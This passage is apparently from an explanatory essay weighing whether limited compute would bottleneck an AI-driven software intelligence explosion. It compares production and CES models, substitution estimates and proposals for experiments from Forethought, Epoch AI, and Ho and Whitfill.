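pace of progress ∝ labour^(λα) · compute^(1−α)

where α is the importance of labour relative to compute. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.3 for labour and 0.5 for compute. Ten times as many researchers with the same compute then double the pace, which four times the compute would do with the same researchers.

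The formula also implies a best way to divide a fixed stock of chips. If x is the share of chips that run AI researchers, and the number of researchers is proportional to the number of those chips, the pace is proportional to x^0.3 · (1 − x)^0.5, which is highest when x is 37.5%. A company that used 5% of its chips to run researchers, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, would reach about two thirds of the highest pace, and one that used 20%, as Greenblatt assumes, would reach 94%.

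### The case that compute binds first

Under this formula, enough researchers can always make up for a lack of chips. Sceptics disagree, arguing that more thinking adds little once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible. They add that each advance takes more experiments as ideas get harder to find, so progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this argument with a CES function:

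pace = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour means effective labour, and labour and compute both equal 1 today. If ρ is below zero and compute stays at 1, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | none |

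Researchers at Epoch AI suggested −0.4, based on an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace machines with workers. Forethought objects that such estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, and that they leave out smarter or faster workers. Companies can also reorganize their research to use abundant labour better. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments at a given level of capability.

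These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish another value. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value makes little difference early on. But with 900 times the labour, the formula gives a speedup of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 30 if ρ is 0.

Experiments that use less compute would not help much if progress requires near-frontier experiments, because these must grow as a company trains larger models. Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's essay, however, rising compute could have hidden a slowdown in new ideas if a few scale-dependent inventions account for most of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded.

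Data from AI companies do not settle whether more labour can make up for a lack of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. A value above 1 means that labour can make up for a lack of compute, and a value below 1 means that compute limits progress however much labour is added. The estimate was 2.58 for compute as a whole but −0.10, effectively zero, for near-frontier experiments.

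The second figure would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments. But the study had little data on research compute and assumed it was a fixed multiple of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when that number changes.

Compute could also prevent an intelligence explosion without setting a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from spending at AI companies that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input, so α is about a third. Ten times as many researchers would then make progress only 1.6 times as fast at λ = 0.6. An α this low would also cut research returns by two thirds, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of those returns below 1, the threshold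 for accelerating progress. Their calculation assumes that companies' spending reflects how useful each input is, which may not hold in such a fast-growing industry.

Companies may also be unwilling to give automated researchers the chips. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that compute is scarce at every leading laboratory and that most of it goes to fairly predictable improvements to the next model. Managers are therefore unlikely to let automated researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it however they choose.

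The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Epoch AI's essay predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year. Forethought, which finds the sceptics' case unconvincing, gives a 10% to 40% chance of a similar increase without more hardware.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. This would show directly how much progress depends on compute, without relying on guesses about imaginary companies. But testing whether the discoveries also work in the largest models would require training a model of that size, and few organizations have enough chips.
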